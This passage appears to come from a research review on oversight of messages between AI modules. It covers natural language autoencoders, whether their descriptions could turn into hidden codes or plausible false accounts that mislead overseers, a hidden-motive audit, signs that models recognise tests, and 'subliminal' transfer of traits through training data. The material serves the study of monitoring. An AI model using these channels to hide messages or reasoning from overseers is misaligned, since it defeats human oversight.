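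Sullivan and Koller also conclude that limiting drift must limit performance. Their theorem doesn't prove that readable reasoning makes a model less accurate, because their definition of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning. Human answers always include some mistakes, so a model that becomes ever more certain of the right answer counts as drifting without limit, even if it reasons in ordinary English. They accept that the change can come entirely from the answers.

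Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school mathematics, either by rewarding correct answers or by imitation. Other small models then tried to guess the final answer from part of the working, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the working was harder to follow after training on rewards. For Qwen there was almost no difference, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop once it had answered. They infer that this drift occurs when a model has to learn something new.

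Copies of Llama or Gemma trained separately on the same rewards were also worse at following each other's written reasoning than copies trained by imitation were. Using a similarly trained model to interpret the text may therefore not solve the problem. However, the measure penalizes reasoning that leaves the decisive step until the end, even if it is clear. All the readers were also models.

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes testing whether agents that talk to each other apply each term to the same events, then restricting them to the terms on which they agree. The procedure repeats the tests to catch later drift. Disagreement fell by 51% among fine-tuned language models. This should make the agents more reliable partners, but two agents that both called children "punks" would pass, even though a person could misread their messages. To protect a human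 overseer, the tests would have to include a person's use of the terms.

### Whether people understand the messages

Of the experiments above, only that of Lazaridou and colleagues measured how well people could use messages from modules trained together. Its networks were tiny by current standards, and its sentences described clip art. The main results for CapRL and Vision-SR1 come from models reading the messages, and the Vision-SR1 paper describes its use of Gemini to judge answers as a proxy for human judgement.

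For *VCap* (2026), annotators checked descriptions of 500 images from a related captioner, which was trained on a different kind of reward, and ranked them against those of rival models. Its captions had the fewest confirmed omissions and the best average rank, although they were three to four times as long as those of the commercial models. This is good evidence that training on a reward can produce accurate text that people prefer. But a check for accuracy can miss pragmatic drift, since "Mike has a hat" would also have passed. To find such drift, people have to do the receiver's task with only the message.

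Such tests are too slow and expensive to run at every step of training, so some researchers build a substitute for the human reader. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) trains a listener to predict where people look as they hear a description, then rewards the speaker according to those predictions. This ties the reward to human behaviour more directly than a question-answering model does. The speaker could still learn to exploit errors in the predicted gaze, as Wang and colleagues' speakers exploited their listener's misplaced confidence, so researchers would still need to test it with real people.

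## Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models trained together to put another model's internal state into words. One model describes the state in English, and the other tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and used it to study Claude's unexpected answers in Russian.

An NLA is convenient for studying how a receiver uses a message because English text is the only link between its two modules and the receiver's task has an exact right answer. The receiver has to reproduce a long list of numbers (3,584 for the small model Qwen2.5-7B), which is harder to guess than a "Yes" to a question about a photograph. A program can measure how close the receiver's numbers come to the originals.

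People also want to rely on the descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an automated auditor investigated a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, the auditor identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could read NLA descriptions and in less than 3% when it had only other tools.

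### From numbers to English and back

An *activation* is the vector that represents a model's internal state at one token and one layer. The method uses three copies of the same model. The *target* stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The *verbalizer*, or sender, gets a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation inserted where one word's vector would normally go. It writes a description of four or five short passages. The *reconstructor*, or receiver, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt and turns its final state into a vector.

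In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The verbalizer received the activation at the line break and described a humorous verse that would probably end in "rabbit". The reconstructor received this description but not the couplet.

If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description, AV the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor, training tries to minimize

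$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot|h)}\big[\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2\big]$$

The reconstruction error is the average squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. Training scales the vectors to a length of 1, so the error depends only on the angle $\theta$ between them and equals $2 - 2\cos\theta$.

The reconstructor learns by moving its output a little closer to the original each time. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, with the accuracy of the reconstruction as its reward. Because both models learn from every batch (co-training), each can adapt to the other's tendencies.

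Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA an error of 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. The team's NLAs for three Claude models had FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

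Like the joint reward in other co-training, the loss does not depend on a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that it doesn't require the description to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. A string of arbitrary symbols would score just as well if the reconstructor had learned to decode it. It might score better, since English grammar rules out most word sequences and so limits how much information a short text can carry.

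### What keeps the descriptions in English

A fresh copy of the target model has never processed an activation in place of a word, and it writes nonsense when given one. Both modules therefore train on examples first. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that break off at random points and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's list from the activation at the point where the passage stops, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from Claude's list. This supervised training typically brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

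The pair's first vocabulary comes from Claude's guesses about what a model might represent, since nobody knows what the activation contains. The examples' style of short paragraphs with bold headings persisted through all the later training.

In some early runs without the supervised start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The concern about the loss is therefore practical as well as theoretical, because the models in these runs found text that they could use but people could not read.

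The second safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe it as a comparison between the probabilities that the verbalizer gives to each next token now and those it gave after the supervised start. Leaving out a logarithm that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied to the error, the verbalizer's reward is roughly

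$$R = -\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2 - \beta \log \frac{\mathrm{AV}(z|h)}{\mathrm{AV}_0(z|h)}$$

where $\mathrm{AV}_0$ is the verbalizer after the supervised start and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike Lee and colleagues' fluency reward, this penalty also depends on the sender's input, because $\mathrm{AV}_0$ works from the activation. If $\mathrm{AV}_0$ would have described a passage as being about dogs, a new description about cats costs the verbalizer something even when the English is perfect. But the penalty can only hold the verbalizer to what it wrote at the start, and those descriptions may have been wrong.

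These safeguards slow the drift from good English but don't stop it, and writing quality declined steadily over training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the descriptions would probably turn into a hidden code eventually under strong enough optimization, although they have not seen this in their runs. In informal experiments, they also found that removing the logarithm from the reward gave much better writing at the same FVE, so FVE does not determine how readable the text is.

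### Rewriting the descriptions

Readable text could also contain a hidden code, for instance in its choice of synonyms or the order of its points. To look for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote finished descriptions and gave the new versions to the reconstructor. If the reconstructor had relied on the original wording, the FVE should have dropped sharply.

Shuffling the points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French each lowered the FVE only slightly. These drops also did not grow over training, as they should have if the pair had been developing a private convention in its wording. The French result is especially persuasive because a code based on English synonyms or punctuation would be unlikely to survive translation. The reconstructor must therefore get most of its information from what the French and English versions share, which is mainly their meaning.

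Two other rewrites did lower the FVE substantially. One removed contradictory claims, and the other compressed the description to two or three sentences. Their effect may have grown later in training. The team does not count this as evidence of a code, because both rewrites remove information. This is clearly right for the summaries. But when two claims about a passage contradict each other, at least one is false, and the reconstructor apparently still did better with the contradictory claims left in. It may use a claim as a clue to the general subject, whether or not the claim is true.

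Denamganaï ran a similar test on an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using descriptions from 60 conversations. The test scored each rewrite by how far it turned the rebuilt vector, divided by the angle between the original rebuilt vector and one rebuilt from a description of a different conversation. A score of 0 means no damage, and 1 means the rewrite was as bad as a description of a different conversation. The median paraphrase scored 0.021, while shuffling all the words in a description scored 0.152. Denamganaï concludes that any convention in the pair concerns word order more than word choice. But shuffled words are harder for anyone to understand, so a convention isn't needed to explain this result.

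The median was low, but some effects were large. About 5% of the paraphrases scored above 0.25, although a model had judged them equivalent to the originals. According to Denamganaï, a person could not have told from the text which ones these would be. If the paraphrases did preserve the meaning, the interpretation gap is large for a few messages and very small for most. No people checked them, so some may have contained changes that the judging model missed. The rewriting model and the verbalizer were both versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and paraphrases from a less closely related model might have caused more damage.

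Another way to look for a private convention is to replace the receiver. Denamganaï describes an experiment in which one model's reconstructor used descriptions written by another model's verbalizer. The descriptions remained usable, but the swap undid the equivalent of about 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Some of what the pair gained from training together therefore did not transfer to an outside receiver.

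### Why a reconstruction score cannot show what the words mean

Denamganaï's relabelling proof explains why no FVE, however high, can guarantee that a person will understand the descriptions correctly. Let $\sigma$ be a rule that replaces every possible text with another one. No two texts may have the same replacement, so a second rule, $\sigma^{-1}$, can always recover the original. Now take a trained NLA, apply $\sigma$ to everything the verbalizer writes, and apply $\sigma^{-1}$ before the reconstructor reads it. The two changes cancel:

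$$(\mathrm{AR} \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ \mathrm{AV}) = \mathrm{AR} \circ \mathrm{AV}$$

The step to the right of $\circ$ happens first. The new pair rebuilds each activation as the same vector the old pair did, so any score that compares only the original and rebuilt vectors stays the same.

Suppose $\sigma$ swaps the words "rabbit" and "mouse". For the couplet about the carrot, the verbalizer now writes that the second line will end in "mouse". The reconstructor swaps the words back and produces the same vector as before. An overseer who reads the description will wrongly expect the line to end in "mouse".

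A second part of the proof deals with the reader. If $J_M$ is how well a reader $M$ can tell true accounts from false ones using the descriptions, then

$$J_M(\sigma \circ \mathrm{AV}) = J_{M \circ \sigma}(\mathrm{AV})$$

On the left, the verbalizer has changed its words and the reader interprets them normally, while on the right, the verbalizer has kept its words and the reader misinterprets them according to $\sigma$. The results are equal, so a reader's success depends on whether the reader and the pair use words the same way. If $\sigma$ matched texts at random, the descriptions would help the reader no more than descriptions of something unrelated.

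The proof shows that misleading NLAs with perfect scores can exist, but it doesn't show that training produces them. Denamganaï accepts that, among the NLAs developers train, those with higher reconstruction scores might also be easier to understand. The penalty also makes a relabelling less likely. If $\mathrm{AV}_0$ would have written "rabbit", writing "mouse" lowers the verbalizer's reward, even though the reconstruction is equally good.

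An editing experiment gives direct evidence that "rabbit" kept its ordinary meaning in the couplet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, "carrots" with "cheese", and "habit" with "house". They rebuilt a vector from each version of the description and added the difference to Claude's activation at the line break. When they added the difference at sufficient strength, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. If the reconstructor had mapped "mouse" to a different meaning, the edit should not have produced a mouse. The method succeeded only about half of the time, and some of the new lines were odd, but the words clearly had something like their usual effect.

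The proof does not cover the rewrite tests, because they give the reconstructor texts that the verbalizer did not write. These tests would expose many relabellings. For example, if $\sigma$ matched texts at random, a French translation would decode into something unrelated and the FVE would drop sharply. But the tests would miss a relabelling that swapped whole concepts. If the reconstructor decoded every expression for a mouse as a rabbit, including "small rodent" and the French "souris", paraphrases and translations would work as well as the original. The tests can therefore rule out a code in the wording, but not a systematic difference in what the claims refer to.

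### Finding the right conversation but not the true account

A description can mislead people without any relabelling. Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify a state, not that it describes the state accurately. A number plate, for example, identifies a car without describing it.

Denamganaï tested this distinction on 96 conversations between people and a chatbot. For each conversation, a model wrote short, true accounts of the topic, the kind of exchange, what the user did and what the assistant did. It then wrote as many as eight altered versions of each account by changing one or two claims. For example, one version changed "reality-shifting adventure" to "time-traveling adventure". A reader received the NLA's description of a single activation from near the end of the conversation and had to pick the true account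 from among the altered versions. In an easier version of the test, the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations.

All the readers were models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stood in for a human reader and chose which account fitted the description. Reconstructors were also used as readers. They converted the description and each account into vectors, then chose the account whose vector was closest in direction to the description's.

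The score, $A$, is the average share of alternatives that a reader ranked below the true account, so guessing gives 0.5. Edited accounts can look slightly unnatural, which might give away the answer. Denamganaï therefore also gave each reader a description from the wrong conversation, recorded its score $A_0$, and calculated the gain as

$$\frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

DeepSeek scored 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with the wrong one, so the description gave it 12% of the possible improvement. These are the gains for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent:

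| Reader | Text it received | Other conversations as alternatives | Close rivals | Close rivals, true account reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | The conversation | 94.7 | 99.7 | 91.8 |
| DeepSeek | The description | 73.3 | 12.0 | 12.5 |
| The NLA's own reconstructor | The description | 58.4 | 17.8 | 2.0 |
| A Gemma NLA's reconstructor | The description | 63.6 | 18.1 | 7.3 |

The descriptions helped readers identify which conversation the activation came from, but hardly helped them reject a false account of it. The two reconstructors showed no statistically significant gain once the true account was reworded, so they had mostly recognized its original phrasing. DeepSeek did use the descriptions. Its score rose to 0.976 when Denamganaï added a nonsense word to both the description and the true account. For an NLA trained on the larger model Gemma-3-12B and tested on 93 conversations,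 DeepSeek's gain against close rival accounts was about 25%, still far below its result from the conversation itself.

The training objective may be one reason. It compares each reconstruction with a single activation and never rewards a description for ruling out alternatives. A description that gets the general subject right may already produce a vector close to the original, leaving little reward for getting the kind of adventure right. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, reports in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026) that the outputs were often plausible but were usually guesses about the surrounding context. Yet Denamganaï notes that Chalnev's descriptions could identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time.

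Another possible explanation was that the verbalizer and its own reconstructor shared a private convention. If so, that reconstructor should gain more from the descriptions than an outside one. For the Qwen NLA, the two gained similar amounts (17.8% and 18.1%). For the Gemma NLA, the pair's own reconstructor gained 12.2 points more than Qwen's when the true account kept its original wording, which suggests that this pair did share a convention. But when the account was reworded, Gemma's own reconstructor gained 18 points less than Qwen's, and Denamganaï could not explain why. A convention can't be the main reason for the failure, because the failure occurred in both NLAs and even the verbalizers' own reconstructors, which would share any convention, had trouble finding the true account.

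Some of the missing details may not have been in the activation in an accessible form, in which case the verbalizer could not have included them in any description. A simple linear model that predicted the conversation's content directly from the activation gained 17.3% against close rivals, but only an insignificant 4.9% once the true account was reworded.

In a second experiment, the activations did contain the information, but the descriptions omitted it. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and Denamganaï also asked each question without the hint to see whether it had changed the answer. A linear model trained on activations from just before the answer could tell moderately well whether the hint had changed it, scoring 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of questions, where 0.5 is chance. None of the 465 descriptions of activations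 from that point mentioned a hint, and no reader gained more than 8% from them in judging whether the hint had changed the answer. The descriptions did echo the hint when the verbalizer worked from activations at the hint itself, so what an overseer can learn from them depends on which activations are described.

Denamganaï's method tests NLAs under harder conditions than normal use. Each reader got one description from one position, while Anthropic's researchers compare descriptions from many positions and look for recurring themes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims are more likely to be true when they recur at nearby tokens, and that claims about general themes are more reliable than specific details. Both NLAs Denamganaï tested also belonged to much smaller models than Claude Opus 4.6. A practised person with many descriptions might do better than these readers, but no one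 has tested people on this task.

### Starting from false claims

A further experiment, which Denamganaï discusses, shows how little the reconstruction score depends on truth. The researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B in the same way except for the examples in the supervised start. One learned from Claude's ordinary guesses. For the other, the researchers asked Claude to write statements about each passage that were related to it but false. After reinforcement learning, a judging model compared the claims in the descriptions with the passages:

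| Examples in the supervised start | Final FVE | Plausible claims at the start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, though its descriptions contained about a tenth as many plausible claims. Training for reconstruction made the false descriptions slightly more plausible and the ordinary ones considerably less plausible. The penalty could not have corrected the second NLA, because it compares a verbalizer with its starting point, and this verbalizer started as a model that had learned to write false statements.

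Even the ordinary NLA made few plausible claims, so the results may apply more to small models than to the ones Anthropic uses. In the Claude NLAs, the rate of false claims was substantial but stayed roughly level during training. The judging model also could check claims only against the passage. A claim that is false of the passage could in principle be true of the model's internal state, though this seems unlikely for most of the claims.

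A false description can still help rebuild an activation because its claims may carry information. Claude's false statements nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which is useful for rebuilding an activation from that point. False details can also reveal the subject. When Claude Opus 4.6 read a passage about Korean historical records, its NLA wrongly named a chronicle that the passage did not mention, but the name indicated the right country and kind of document. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that, on average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction most, followed by a false claim related to the passage, then an unrelated false claim. The reconstructor therefore favours true claims to some extent, but not reliably enough to be used to check individual claims.

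This also explains how an NLA can pass the paraphrase test and still mislead people. Suppose the passage is "The dog eats the apples" and the description is "A recipe for apple cake that ends with the word 'apples'." A good paraphrase or French translation of the description is still about a recipe for apple cake. If the verbalizer often describes passages about apples this way, the reconstructor can learn to rebuild the right kind of activation from any of these versions. The FVE barely changes, because the information is in the meaning of the text. But an overseer takes the description as fact and concludes that the model was processing a recipe.

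The formula $I(Y;M|S)$ would show almost no interpretation gap here, just as it can fail to detect pragmatic drift. But unlike "Mike has a hat", which was true, an NLA's description can be false.

An overseer who has the passage can easily see that it contains no recipe, but claims about what a model believes are much harder to check. Anthropic reports that, for 26% of the problems in a well-known programming benchmark, NLA descriptions showed signs that Claude recognized it was being tested, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these signs tended to become rarer when they made test prompts more realistic, as one would expect if the descriptions were accurate. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the result would be the same if the activation encoded only how artificial the prompt looked and the verbalizer described this as a belief about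 being tested.

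## Models trained on text written by other models

Developers can also save messages between modules to use as training data. A company might train its refund approver on thousands of old summaries so that it gets used to their style, or train a cheaper model to replace the summarizer. In *distillation*, a student model learns to imitate the output of a teacher model.

When a receiver reads a message $m$ and a question $q$, its weights $\theta$ stay fixed and it answers according to $p_\theta(y|m,q)$. Once the message leaves the receiver's input, its influence ends. In training, the developer instead changes the weights so that the message becomes more probable after the prompt $x$ that produced it:

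$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(m|x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The model then answers later questions according to $p_{\theta'}(y|q)$, with no message present. Since the same weights handle every subject, training on one kind of text can change what the model writes on other subjects. An overseer won't find the cause in the log of the later conversation.

### A preference passed on through numbers

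Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case of this in 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) closely followed the earlier team's method in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. They told one copy of a model that it loved a certain animal, such as owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. A filter kept only plain lists of whole numbers below 1,000. They then trained a second copy on 30,000 of these lists. The second copy was never given the instruction about owls, but after training it named owls as its favourite animal more often.

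The effect can be large. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on 10,000 lists from a teacher model that favored wolves. Under the best settings with Qwen's usual system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of its input), the share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) measured how far training on numbers moved student models' internal representations of unrelated images towards the teacher's trait. The average shift was 5.44% for students of teachers with a trait and −0.08% for students of a teacher without one, so training on numbers does not cause the shift by itself.

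Reading the lists reveals much less than training on them. According to Hadley and Gultepe, Cloud and colleagues asked other models to judge the text and put it in a model's prompt as examples. Neither method identified the trait.

One reason is that a difference too small to notice in one list can be unmistakable across thousands. For example, if the digit 8 made up 10% of an ordinary model's digits and 11% of the owl-loving teacher's, a list of ten three-digit numbers would contain an average of 3 eights from the ordinary model and 3.3 from the teacher. Over 10,000 lists, the difference would be 3,000 eights, about 18 times the standard deviation due to chance. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples.

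The teacher model finishes writing before the student model starts learning, and it gets no reward for being understood. This process therefore doesn't need a teacher that adapts to its student, unlike a private convention that develops from a joint reward.

### Why the starting model matters

In the early experiments, a preference passed between copies of one model but not between different models. Cloud and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to expect this. In a simplified version of their argument, the teacher has the student's weights plus a small change $\Delta$, which gives it the trait. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output changes with each weight. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. To see whether this step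 goes in the teacher's direction, take its dot product with $\Delta$:

$$\Delta \cdot \eta J^{\top} J \Delta = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The result can't be negative, so imitating the teacher never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because $\Delta$ is no longer a small change to the student. Even if they start from the same weights, the argument proves only that the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, which may not be far enough to acquire the trait.

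Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether a shared start is strictly necessary. They used small open models, mostly from the Pythia family, whose developers had varied the starting weights and the order of the training data. The team compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased model's numbers. The table gives the share of students that preferred the teacher's animal more than any control did, and how much those students had gained over their own controls:

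| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance would rarely put more than about 5% of students above every control, so some transfer occurred in every row. Transfer between unrelated models was usually slight, and the strongest cases for Pythia often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, but having one makes a great difference.

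Influence may pass between models more easily through ordinary prose. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text passed positive feelings about subjects such as Catholicism and New York City between model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) adds that transfer across models is possible when the teacher's prompts cover a broad range of topics. But prose can hint at an attitude through its details or adjectives, and a careful reader might notice this. These results are therefore weaker evidence of an influence outside the text's meaning than similar results with lists of numbers would be.

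### Accidental links and related traits

A teacher model's preference for cats could affect the numbers it writes through a meaningful association. For example, it might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. The preference could also disturb the model's computation in ways that happen to favour certain digits. Hadley and Gultepe tried to separate these explanations by adding random noise to the model's weights and using the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Noise should obscure meaningful associations but create more accidental ones. The shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model, which supports the accidental explanation. Hadley and Gultepe accept that this doesn't show that accidental associations explain the whole shift in a model without added noise.

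In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that some of the traces were meaningful. Teacher models wrote higher numbers when their preferred animal was larger or faster. But when Kim and Choi equalized the average size of the numbers from a raven teacher and a snail teacher, students acquired as much of the preference as before. The students therefore hadn't learned the preference from this pattern, even though a person could make sense of it.

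*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) is harder to reconcile with the accidental explanation. If the links were entirely accidental, there would be no reason for prompts about similar things to produce similar effects. Zhao and Zhong gave each teacher one of 30 traits from a category such as colours or cities, then measured how much the student's probability of naming each of the 30 had grown. A teacher given a preference for emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald", and gains were larger within groups of related traits in all 30 conditions they tested. Some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75.3% of cases. This is evidence that the teacher's trait was transmitted, because with 30 candidates chance alone would give about 97%.

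These findings may be compatible. A model probably represents emerald and green similarly, so the two could affect its numbers in similar ways even if the link from colours to numbers is accidental.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism of this kind. The team subtracted a model's average internal state under a neutral prompt from its state under a prompt such as "You love cats." The result is a *steering vector*, which can be added to a model's internal state to produce the trait without the prompt. When the team removed this vector from the teacher as it wrote numbers, students trained on those numbers picked up almost none of the trait. When they added the vector and left out the prompt, students did pick up the trait. Students also developed a similar vector during training, and undoing that change removed more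 than half of the trait.

On this account, some of a vector's effects follow from its meaning, such as praising cats, while others are specific to one model, such as favouring certain digits. A student that is a copy of the teacher can reproduce the digits by learning the vector, which also makes it praise cats. In a different model, the same digits aren't linked to that vector.

Hadley and Gultepe found such a vector in students whose teachers had received one directly, but not in students of prompted teachers. They derived their comparison vector from requests to talk about an animal, not from the prompt that gave the teacher its preference, so a poor match is less surprising. But they also failed to learn a vector from the prompted teachers' numbers, which is harder to reconcile with Blank and colleagues' account. The two teams used different models, which may explain part of the disagreement.

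### Dependence on training method and system prompt

Most of these experiments use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a cheap way to train a large model. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices, $\alpha$ scales the correction, and the rank $r$ limits its complexity. Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of low-rank training. In their wolf experiment, the student mentioned a wolf in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with low-rank training.

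Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model when they trained all of its weights. Transfer therefore does not require LoRA in every model, though this one was far smaller than the Qwen model. When they raised the learning rate enough, they also found transfer with a simple training algorithm that Blank and colleagues had thought could not produce it. A failure to find the effect may therefore show only that the settings were unsuitable.

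The effect also depends on the system prompt. At rank 32, the wolf student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under Qwen's usual prompt, but in only 12.9% when Nief and colleagues removed that prompt. Another student, trained with a prompt that began "You are ChatGPT", mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under the same prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's. When the team switched off the learned correction at the word "Qwen" alone, in students that had acquired a preference for cats or eagles, most of the effect disappeared.

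Nief and colleagues see this dependence on the system prompt as a sign that the effect is fragile. It also creates a risk for overseers, because a company could miss a trait if it checks a trained module under one system prompt and runs it under another. The effect is strongest when the prompt is the same in training and in use, as it normally would be for a module with a fixed role.

### Skills as well as preferences

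In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student could acquire something more complicated than a favourite animal, which a one-line prompt can easily produce. They trained a teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a string of words, which raised its accuracy to 95.2%. The teacher then answered ordinary requests, and the team removed every example with words related to counting letters or spelling, which left 11,000. A student trained on the remaining answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another version of the experiment, the student reached only 44.1%, while a control student trained on answers from a model that had not been trained to count stayed at 26.6%. No system prompt the team tried raised accuracy above 29.8%.

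This experiment used ordinary prose, which is more relevant to messages between modules than lists of numbers are. As before, the skill did not pass to a different model. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although the same model reached 80.9% when trained directly on the task.

Other traits passed on less readily through text alone. One teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network. Its student explained 38% of the variance in those outputs when it learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, but none when it learned only from the words the teacher had chosen. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students with access to the probabilities copied this rule in 23.5% of such cases after 90,000 lists of numbers, while a student given only the numbers needed 4.5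 million lists and reached at most 17.0%. Message logs normally contain the text but not the probabilities, so the text-only results better indicate what a log could transmit.

The random-network task also tests whether a single steering vector can reproduce what the student learned. The best vector Dubiński and colleagues found did as well as the student on ordinary inputs. When they shifted every input by half a unit, the vector explained 11% of the variance and the student 29%. The student had evidently learned something that one vector at one layer could not reproduce.

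### Where the signal is in the text

Kim and Choi tested whether a few characters carry a teacher model's trait, in which case a developer could delete them. They found the digit or symbol that a teacher with a trait overused most, banned it, and generated the text again. A new overused character appeared in 102 of the 192 combinations of trait, model and text format. When they banned all digits, a teacher whose trait was a love of snails wrote "snail" in its lists, and when they banned that word, it wrote fragments such as "snai".

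People's measurements of the text are also a poor guide to what a student model will learn. After the widest ban, the character frequencies of the raven and snail teachers still differed 81% as much as before, but transfer to a student fell to a quarter of its previous level. An auditor who compared frequencies would have concluded that the ban had achieved little.

Whether the signal lies in the order of the numbers or in how often each appears seems to vary between models. Tang and colleagues destroyed any pattern in the order by replacing each number in the lists with one drawn at random according to how often the teacher used it. Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect, but OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%. In earlier work on larger models, shuffling the numbers had removed most of the effect.

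### From training data to ordinary messages

These experiments show that when a model's weights are updated on thousands of examples, the text can carry an influence that no human reader sees and no sender intends. They are not evidence that an answerer picks up a describer's hidden preference by reading one description of a dog.

Some systems of modules meet the conditions for subliminal learning. The modules are often copies of one model under different system prompts, as the teacher and student are, and a busy company could collect 10,000 summaries quickly. If it trained the approver on them, the approver might acquire a tendency that the summarizer's prompt created but the summaries never expressed. Small variations in wording that look like noise in each summary would together act as a channel. But the experimenters gave their teachers strong, artificial traits, and Dubiński and colleagues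 say they have not established how much the effect matters in commercial training. Real summaries would also express many of the summarizer's tendencies openly, and the approver could learn those in the usual way.

Somewhat similar effects can occur when a model only reads text, without being trained on it. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) combined many small wording choices, each with a weak effect, and strongly shifted models' answers to unrelated questions without changing the models' weights. This is an interpretation gap in the ordinary sense. However, the researchers selected the wordings for their effect. The wording choices of a sender with no such aim would often push in opposite directions and partly cancel out.

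Evidence from agents in conversation is weaker. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, found that a bias could pass along a chain of agents through messages that never mentioned it. However, they had set up the first agent to spread the bias, it weakened at each step, and the average effect on truthfulness was no more than one percentage point. Ideas that agents state openly can spread too, though an overseer can see them by reading the messages. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, judge that risk to be real but limited at present, and a short warning in the agents' instructions almost stopped the spread.

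## Testing for the divergence and reducing it

An overseer can measure the interpretation gap in a working system by changing a message's form but not its meaning, then rerunning the receiver. The overseer needs a log of the receiver's complete input, because the instructions and the question have to stay the same in every run.

### Rewriting a message and rerunning the receiver

This example uses the describer and the answerer again, and its numbers are invented. The log contains the message "The dog eats the apples" and the question "Is the animal eating fruit?"

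The tester writes five rewrites, ideally in forms that the describer has used elsewhere in the log. Five people who resemble the system's overseers compare each one with the original, with the question and any earlier messages in view, and judge whether it says the same thing. Three of them object to "The dog has the apples", since a dog can have apples without eating them, so the tester drops it. Only then does the tester run the answerer, 200 times on each remaining rewrite and 400 times on the original, in two batches:

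| Message | "Yes" in 200 runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "The dog eats the apples", first batch | 164 | 82% |
| "The dog eats the apples", second batch | 158 | 79% |
| The same words after a stray space, with a small "t" | 161 | 80.5% |
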